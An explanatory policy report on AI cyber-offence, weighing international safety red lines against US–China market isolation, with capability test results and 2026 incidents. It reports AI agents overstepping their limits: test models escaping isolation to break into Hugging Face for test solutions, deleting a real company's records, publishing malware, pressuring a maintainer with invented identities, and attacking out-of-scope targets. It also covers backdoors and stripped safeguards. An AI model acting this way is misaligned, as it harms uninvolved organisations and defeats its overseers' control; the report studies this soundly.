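# International Dialogue on Safety Boundaries for AI Cyber-Offence

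## What AI cyber-offence is and why it crosses borders

AI cyber-offence is the use of AI to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems without permission, whether a person directs the AI or it acts on its own. By late 2026 the strongest systems could carry out a full attack on a simulated company network, and several had entered real networks that nobody had told them to attack. Researchers, companies and governments, especially those of the United States and China, have responded in part by discussing safety boundaries, which are agreed limits on what AI systems may do in cyberspace or on what abilities a developer may release. Campaigners and scientists often call these "red lines". The rival approach is market isolation, in which a country keeps another country's models, chips or services out of its market, or withholds its own from that country.

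### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend to allow. An exploit is the code or series of steps that uses the flaw to gain access. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

An AI agent can act on all this, whereas a chatbot can only explain it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes agents as models connected to tools and designed to work through many steps on their own. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes the Cambridge computer scientist Hanna Foerster, who attributes much of the danger to the "harness", the software around a model that gives it files to read and code to run. If she is right, a limit that covers only the model leaves out part of the agent's ability.

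Finding a software flaw takes the same work whether the finder means to repair it or to break in. New Zealand's NCSC notes in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that software developers benefit when a model finds flaws efficiently, but that attackers can use the same findings at greater speed and scale than before. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest ability of their time), has used them for defence. Over two weeks, its staff used a range of these models to look for mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, and they found and fixed several real ones. This work differs from an attack because the owner permitted it, but a model cannot easily tell from a request whether the owner has given permission.

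The difference between closed and open-weight models matters for any agreement between countries. The developer of a closed model runs it on servers it controls, so it can monitor use, block requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, then run and modify them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists benefits of open-weight models, including private hosting, lower cost and safety research that needs access to the parameters. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

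### Misuse, state operations and agents that act unasked

The most obvious danger is a person who misuses a model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, surveillance and fraud.

States use the same tools. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run predominantly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), an opinion article by Imran Khalid, says the suspected attackers, a group linked to the Chinese state, used Claude to automate espionage against roughly 30 organisations. The article also cites a June press report that the US National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model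 for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers embedded at the agency.

An agent can also break into a system without being asked to. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a case from the institute's own testing, distinguishes deliberate misuse from this kind of harm, which comes from capable agents in research or privileged settings that exceed their authorised scope. Police can pursue a criminal, and governments can bargain with one another or retaliate. But when an agent intrudes unasked, there may be no culprit with a motive, so a rule has to bind whoever runs the agent.

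### How capable the systems are

AISI tracks progress partly by the length of task a model can finish. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each exercise in its suite, then calculates the longest task a model can complete with a success rate of at least 80 per cent. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, the length grows a little under threefold at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. Two models from the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded the faster trend. It is hard to say by how much, because only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them.

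Cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through from a foothold inside, leave more room to measure improvement. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Eight months later, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no way in planted by its builders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

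GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a simulated network on its own in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The article also gives good reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

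Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

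OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of its internal safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to use them without human direction. The Critical level is a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which a duty or prohibition begins to apply. OpenAI had set this duty for itself, and it released the model broadly, with stronger protections, on the day it announced the finding.

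Chinese developers make the leading open-weight models, which trail the closed ones by months. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average it reached step 17 of the cyber range The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu AI. Kimi K3 finished the range once in ten attempts. The gap looks wider on the 41 known browser flaws tested in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, where the best models ran code of their choice on the target for 20 flaws and Kimi K3 did so for none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

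That month AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, Moonshot's next model matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new ranges, although neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot published the weights in November. Anthropic could still supervise the use of this ability in June, but about five months later it was open to anyone with enough computing power, a gap within AISI's estimate.

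### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face is a US company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and run the intrusion from end to end. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It did not know who was responsible and had already gone to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the case was likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure.

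Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it had been testing internally for hacking ability with some safeguards off. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, and nobody had instructed the models to attack a real company. But they found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. They also entered four accounts on four other online services, which OpenAI did not name at the time.

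OpenAI's later technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hostile actions.

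Hugging Face also needed AI to reconstruct what so many actions had done. It first tried frontier models that companies sell as an online service, but the providers' filters blocked the work. The analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack material, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The American company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate the American intruder. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from spreading further. Wei (2026), a former correspondent of Chinese state television, concludes in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models are not inherently safer.

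That reading is partly fair. Hugging Face benefited from a capable model that it could run itself, and the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at the time happened to be Chinese. A US ban on Chinese models would have taken it away. Hugging Face also said that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. The lack of filters that helped the investigators would help an attacker just as much.

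### Other test models in real systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted other developers to review their own records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, and later found a fourth case in transcripts that its first scan had missed. All four occurred in exercises run by one outside partner, which told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, it did have access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and deleted records there. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that its surroundings were real.

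Anthropic at first called these cases closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour, but changed its view after a longer study. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. But when researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the network was real, it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

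Government testers at AISI had a similar experience in late July, when they ran a security challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately left internet access open. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that several cases came close to causing it.

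Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). A case involving Google's Gemini followed in September and affected three companies, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

It is unclear whether newer models stay within their authorised scope more reliably than older ones. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra did so more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. But later that month, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that, in simulated security tests, Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than its predecessors. Both findings may be correct, since the tests differed and AISI had turned off the filters meant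 to block such actions.

### Whose limit would have applied

*Why we can't rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks, a specialist in US–China technology, as saying that "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state borders." The Hugging Face case is one of the weaker examples of this, because the developer and victim were both American and the US government could have required stricter isolation for such tests without involving other countries.

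Other cases are harder to place under one authority, and probably no government acting alone could have set and enforced a limit that covered them all. In the spring of 2026, Khalid recounts, OpenAI agents took over a disused German software wiki as a message board and posted there roughly 18,000 times. The agents that targeted an open-source maintainer ran on American models inside a British government laboratory. In the espionage campaign of 2025, the suspected operators were Chinese and used an American model, whose vendor caught them. The Chinese government could forbid Moonshot to publish its next set of weights, but no one can recall the existing copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The US government has authority over OpenAI and Anthropic but not over how a Chinese laboratory tests its models. The British government can examine models from both countries, but the main developers answer to other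 governments.

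## Keeping rival AI out of the market, and what that can achieve

A government with no authority over a foreign developer can decide which models, chips and services cross its own border. The United States used that power repeatedly in 2026, mostly against China. It barred one Chinese company's technology from federal networks, threatened others with sanctions and tightened controls on the chips that Chinese laboratories use. As of early December, none of these measures stopped private American companies from downloading and running Chinese models.

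### The instruments

Procurement rules are the narrowest tool, since they cover only what a government buys and runs. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued an order banning the technology of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants to extend the ban to every model from a "foreign adversary" through his No Adversarial AI Act, which he promotes in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill. MeriTalk reports that it would let agencies use such models only with approval from Congress and the Office of Management and Budget.

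Security advisories are not binding. Three US agencies issued the main advisory of 2026 in September. It lists three urgent tasks for American AI developers: watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive, and share intelligence with one another. None of these tasks concerns businesses that use Chinese models.

Restrictions on hosting would reach much further, because many firms rent an open-weight model from a cloud provider instead of running it themselves. A government can therefore affect thousands of users through a handful of hosts. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the Commerce Department already has a programme under which it could forbid American firms to host Chinese models or route traffic to Chinese services. The department used those powers against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and against Chinese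 connected vehicles in 2025, but has not used them against AI models. Lawfare also mentions calls to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, but no such liability exists.

The Entity List is a Commerce Department list of organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a licence. Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, is on it, but the listing does not restrict Americans' use of Zhipu's models, and the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have both built them into their products. Some members of Congress want to use the list to punish companies for copying American models. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft bill that would have the government identify offenders and consider listing them, or sanctioning them under a 1977 emergency-powers law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*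 reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill of this kind on 22 April.

Chip export controls, in force since October 2022, target the developer rather than the model. A laboratory with fewer advanced chips will probably train weaker models, or take longer to train equally capable ones. But a Chinese company could avoid the controls by renting American chips in a foreign data centre, such as one in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a figure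 that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Linked data centres count as one towards this threshold. Nvidia's H100 chip scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a laboratory needs to train a leading model.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many US-owned buyers are exempt. The Commerce Department will take comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change. In the same document, the department formally dropped a control on exporting model weights. The Biden administration had issued that control in its last days, and the next administration had declined to enforce it.

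The US government has also withheld American models from foreigners. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it temporarily switched both models off for everyone, including American cyber defenders (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department later eased the block.

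### Kimi K3 and the July debate

Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose hacking ability the British and American institutes tested that month, started a public argument over these scattered measures. The company released the model on 16 July 2026, priced well below comparable American systems, and published the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that computing systems built on Huawei's and Alibaba's own chips could already run it.

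On 20 July the news site Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration were reviving an effort to impose de facto bans on Chinese models. The Commerce Department had circulated draft rules in the summer of 2025, but officials who worried about innovation blocked them. One of the site's sources now expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban, made up of procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on American users. Zhang (2026) relays the Axios report in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that other ideas in circulation included a national emergency declaration, warning letters from financial regulators and compulsory disclosure.

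Industry mostly objected. In a letter, 179 AI companies urged the administration not to restrict open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted action against distillation by companies in authoritarian states. It also wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The companies involved had commercial interests at stake. Nvidia, which supported the letter, sells chips that run anybody's model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that Kimi K3 undercut. The International Center for Law and Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* notes that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had by then become head of strategic futures at OpenAI. Ball suggested that agencies could get companies to avoid Chinese models without a ban, by issuing enough non-binding guidance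 to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around them. OpenAI signed the letter, which suggests that its management did not share this view, or at least did not want to defend it in public.

### The accusation of distillation

Officials' second complaint about Kimi K3 was that Moonshot had built it partly by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and any intermediate reasoning it can get, and trains its own model to produce similar outputs. Developers often do this with their own models or with permission. The dispute is about large-scale copying that breaks the owner's terms.

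In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six China-based companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of industrial-scale distillation of American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that they took billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly reached the models through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

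Some of the details are inconsistent. The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 itself came out in early 2025, before that period ended. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought there had been too little time for Fable 5 to have much effect on Kimi K3. Large-scale distillation may still have happened, but these objections weaken the claim that it explains a particular model.

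China's replies varied. Moonshot denied distilling Kimi K3 from other models. The foreign ministry called the charges "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but spent most of its statement defending the practice. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said some American firms have distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext.

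The effect of market isolation depends a good deal on how much Chinese progress relies on copying. If Chinese developers rely heavily on the outputs of American models, closing accounts and blocking resellers should slow development of the next Chinese model, including its ability to find and exploit flaws. The same measures will achieve much less if Moonshot's engineers did most of the work themselves.

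### The House committees' report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor) about their use of Chinese models, and had received classified briefings.

The House Homeland Security Committee lists five findings. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track. They choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and because no American open-weight model competes at the same price. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent. The risks are growing, partly because a model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary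 evaluations miss.

In their foreword, the chairmen compare this to the case of Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the two companies' network equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than that equipment, because anyone can adapt and rename a model and pass it on inside another product.

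Their strongest evidence on cyber-offence dates from September, when an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users can strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen conclude that one can no longer assume a safe six-month American lead in cybersecurity. The five-month gap is within the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI had estimated in July, but an attacker can now do more with a model that is five months old.

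The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) highlights an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models inside a product). The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This would go further than the DHS order by covering private contractors and utilities, but it would not be a general ban. None of the recommendations has legal force until Congress or an agency acts.

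### The case for isolation

The most concrete worry is that companies will come to depend on Chinese models. Kimi K3's weights are free to download, but its licence requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A hospital or power company that builds its software around such a model may find later versions more expensive or unavailable, possibly during a diplomatic crisis. Avoiding this dependence at the start is cheaper than replacing the model later, which is the lesson the committees draw from Huawei.

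The security argument is that critical systems should not run code nobody has checked. When the US testing centre CAISI asked one DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams, the model complied every time, while comparable American models refused nearly all such requests. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on topics sensitive to the Chinese government. This could be an accident of training, but an organisation that runs the code is exposed to the flaws whether or not they are deliberate. Somebody could also plant a flaw in a model that only a very specific input activates, and War on the Rocks points out that a model with such a flaw can pass leading safety benchmarks. According to Microsoft's documentation, the company has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, which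 include the Chinese open-weight ones, so customers must evaluate them themselves.

Chip controls could serve a different purpose by delaying rival models. In another report, the House Select Committee on the CCP argues that China still cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it needs, and that weaker chips lead to weaker models. Even a few months' delay would help cyber defence. As long as only supervised, closed models can find a certain class of flaw, software makers can use them to repair their products before an equally capable open-weight model becomes publicly available.

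Controls might also serve as leverage, since a government can offer to relax them in return for a promise, but the case for this is weaker than it looks. Beijing has apparently favoured domestic chips even when this causes near-term shortages, as Lohn (2026) told the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, possibly because it fears that a supplier could cut it off in a crisis. As China becomes better prepared to do without American chips, it will give up less to get them. The United States would also have to be willing to relax the controls, which would be politically awkward after describing them as essential to national security.

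### What a ban changes, and for whom

Suppose country A bans a capable open-weight model developed in country B. Companies in A may no longer host, sell or use it. But the weights have been online for a month, and people in dozens of countries have copies.

The first case is a logistics firm in A that rents the model from a local cloud provider to write code and check its server logs. After the ban, the provider withdraws the model and the firm moves to a closed domestic one, probably at a higher price. Its network no longer contains code from a model that nobody in A had examined, and if it had been using an online service in B, its data no longer goes there. But if the firm suffers an intrusion and its new supplier's filters block the attack material, it cannot turn to the banned model for help, whereas Hugging Face was able to fall back on a Chinese model in July. The ban may also be incomplete,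 because a product the firm buys from someone else could still contain the model under another name.

Little changes for a criminal in a third country. The criminal's copy of the model still works, and further training or a cleverly worded prompt can get round its safeguards, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). Cloud companies in A will not host the model, but others will, or the criminal can use private machines. The logistics firm's unpatched servers are as exposed as before. If anything, its defenders are slightly worse off, because they have lost a tool that the attacker still has.

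B's intelligence service loses a possible way into A's networks, because it can no longer count on A's companies running a model whose weaknesses it knows or sending their data to an AI service under B's laws. It can still attack from outside as well as before. It can use the published weights, or perhaps an unpublished version that the developer supplies privately, and an agency with a large budget can also build its own tools.

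The South Korean breaches that the House chairmen cite as an early warning fit this pattern. Over a few days in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen are right that freely available Chinese models can do serious damage, but restricting which models the banks could buy would not have kept this attacker out.

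A ban on foreign models also does not restrict domestic ones. The models that broke out of tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in 2026 were all American, so even the strictest ban on Chinese AI would not have covered them.

### Test first, then restrict

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author once led AI diplomacy at the State Department, proposes a middle course between banning Chinese models and ignoring them. The government would first test the models quickly and publish the results. Quick testing is feasible, since CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but those findings then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The results would inform standards for all models, foreign and domestic, on issues such as hidden backdoors and how easily an attacker can hijack an agent. Cloud providers would adopt the standards voluntarily at first, and government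 buyers would later require them in contracts. Restrictions would come last and target particular models, developers or uses that had failed. The author thinks the testing would cost $60 million a year and expects that no current Chinese model would pass.

A restriction based on published measurements is easier to defend in court, and allies are more likely to copy it. Keeping the measurements secret undermines this. Granados Hernández observes in *AI Confusion* that allied governments cannot see the benchmarks in one US testing framework, so they cannot know what counts as safe or whether Washington will change the criteria. However well funded the testing is, a pass does not prove a model safe if a hidden flaw can survive ordinary evaluation. It is therefore reasonable to keep models of uncertain origin out of a power grid even when they have passed. That caution should not be limited to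 Chinese models. When the company Protect AI scanned models on Hugging Face in 2025, it flagged about 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models, from developers of all kinds.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* would also tighten chip controls and sanction companies that distil American models. *Regulate, Don't Ban* rejects these measures. It favours one set of safety tests for all capable models, with Chinese ones allowed on the market if they pass, and would leave copying disputes to the US International Trade Commission, which handles intellectual-property complaints about imports. Separating safety from copying in this way seems sounder for cyber risk, because whether a model was copied does not determine whether it is dangerous.

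Chinese critics distrust even the testing. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Global Times that US think tanks and security firms run "security tests" on Chinese models to frighten companies away, and another analyst called this "soft decoupling". Ball's remark about regulatory risk supports the argument in *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, argued that restrictions would be hard to enforce and would hurt American companies that benefit from Chinese models. The objection about enforcement is correct for downloaded weights but applies much less to a cloud provider or a federal agency. The complaint of unfairness is harder to sustain, because China itself requires every developer, foreign or domestic, to submit a model for government review, mainly of political content, before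 offering it to the Chinese public.

### Isolation alongside dialogue

Keeping rival AI out works best against dangers that an organisation would bring into its own systems: insecure code, hidden triggers, data flows to a foreign service, and reliance on a supplier who may withdraw. Bans in government networks and critical infrastructure reduce these dangers with tolerable drawbacks. Chip controls may delay the next capable open-weight model, but the length of any delay is uncertain and China is working to shorten it. The remaining threats include criminals with copies of the models, foreign intelligence services with their own tools, and domestic AI agents that exceed their instructions. These make up the larger part of the cyber-offence problem, and reducing them requires either better defences or some restraint by developers in both countries, which trade measures alone cannot produce.

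In practice, governments pursue both boycotts and cooperation. China threatened countermeasures in September, but in the same statement it noted that the US and Chinese presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI, and it offered "constructive and professional discussions". Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* instead presents a boycott of Chinese models or a cooperative programme of safety reviews as a choice Washington must make.

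Some restrictions on rival AI hinder talks more than others. A ban on foreign software in a country's own ministries requires nothing of the other side, and China can hardly object to one on principle. Sanctions on Moonshot or Zhipu would hit the companies whose release decisions a safety boundary would have to govern, and whose engineers would have to cooperate with any joint test. A total ban would also leave these companies with no American sales to lose by ignoring an American safety standard. If the United States wants an agreement on what developers may release, it has reason to keep its restrictions narrow and tie them to published tests, so that a Chinese company can see what it would have to change.

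## What a safety boundary for cyber-offence would say

A developer can keep to a safety boundary only if the wording makes clear what the developer must build, withhold or prevent. The published proposals share the phrase "red line" but differ on these requirements. Some would forbid a skill and others an action, while several of the more recent ones set a skill level at which testing and delay begin.

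### Four things a boundary can limit

A capability limit applies to what a model can do, regardless of who uses it or why. The developer has to measure the model's capability before release, then withhold or weaken any model that exceeds the limit. A government has to set the limit, check the developer's measurement and have the legal power to stop a release. Nobody needs to judge motives, which is an advantage in an agreement between rivals, but the limit affects legitimate users, such as a hospital's security team, as much as criminals.

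A limit on behaviour concerns what an AI agent does on its own. The developer has to train the agent to stay within the systems it has permission to enter, isolate it during tests and be able to stop it. Supporters of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, argue that such a limit must hold even when a user tells the system to break it. Their paper *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* calls for regulators to demand proof before deployment, as nuclear regulators do before a plant operates. It also concedes that the developers of many current language models probably could not supply that proof.

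Limits on use apply to people and organisations. A developer can refuse requests and close accounts, but governments have to do most of the work by prosecuting criminals and restraining their own intelligence agencies, which is harder. Once an agency runs its own copy of a model, the developer cannot see how the agency uses it.

Access limits determine who may obtain a model. The developer has to check users' identities, protect the weights from theft and not publish them. A government has to help decide who counts as a legitimate defender. The US licence requirement that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 was an access limit based on nationality. A safety boundary would more sensibly depend on what the user intends to do and how well the user protects the model. Both are harder to check than nationality, but foreign defenders could then qualify.

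Most proposals mix these limits without saying so, perhaps partly because different specialists think about different parts of the problem. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) observes that AI-enabled cyber risk spans three disciplines whose communities barely treat it as one subject. Official frameworks also divide the subject in their own ways. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 separates "endogenous", "application" and "derivative" risks and covers agents in a separate framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The first two terms correspond roughly to dangers within the model and dangers from its use.

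### The wording of the main proposals

The best-known cyber clause comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among those who signed the statement from the March 2024 Beijing meeting. The signatories wrote in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that no AI system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

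The words "be able to" make this a limit on capability. The same statement's clause on power-seeking limits behaviour, because it forbids AI systems to "take actions" of a certain kind. The word "autonomously" narrows the cyber clause a good deal, since the clause does not cover a model that helps a human attacker at every step, however useful the help is. The signatories could have used the broader wording of their clause on weapons of mass destruction, under which no system should substantially increase people's ability to design them.

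FAR.AI, a non-profit that supported the meetings, left out the qualifiers "autonomously" and "serious" in its summary, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. According to the summary, the scientists wanted to prohibit the development of systems that enable cyber-attacks. That prohibition would rule out nearly every capable coding model.

The Beijing signatories also put the burden of proof on developers and tied their red lines to trade. A country's access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that its domestic rules met a common standard. Exclusion would then be a penalty for ignoring a shared rule, and American companies would be as exposed to it as Chinese ones.

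Participants at the IDAIS meeting in London in April 2026 asked governments and developers to agree on cyber capability thresholds, but gave no figure for any of them. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before deployment, and its release would be delayed where warranted. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" to set out these requirements because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough.

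Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement in English and in an official Chinese translation. The statement is about "non-state actors", which the two versions define differently. The English footnote defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that have the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm under contract to an intelligence service is therefore a non-state actor under the English definition but apparently not under the Chinese one. This may just be a loose translation, but diplomats would have to settle it before they could use the text.

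The Global Call contains no cyber clause. It mentions "national and international security concerns" among the dangers of AI and urges governments to agree on verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, now weeks away. Some of its supporters tried to supply the detail in December 2025, at a closed session of 76 experts from 16 countries in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the session and lists three unacceptable cyber risks: facilitating large-scale attacks, "autonomous zero-day discovery", and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The participants did not reach full consensus on any wording.

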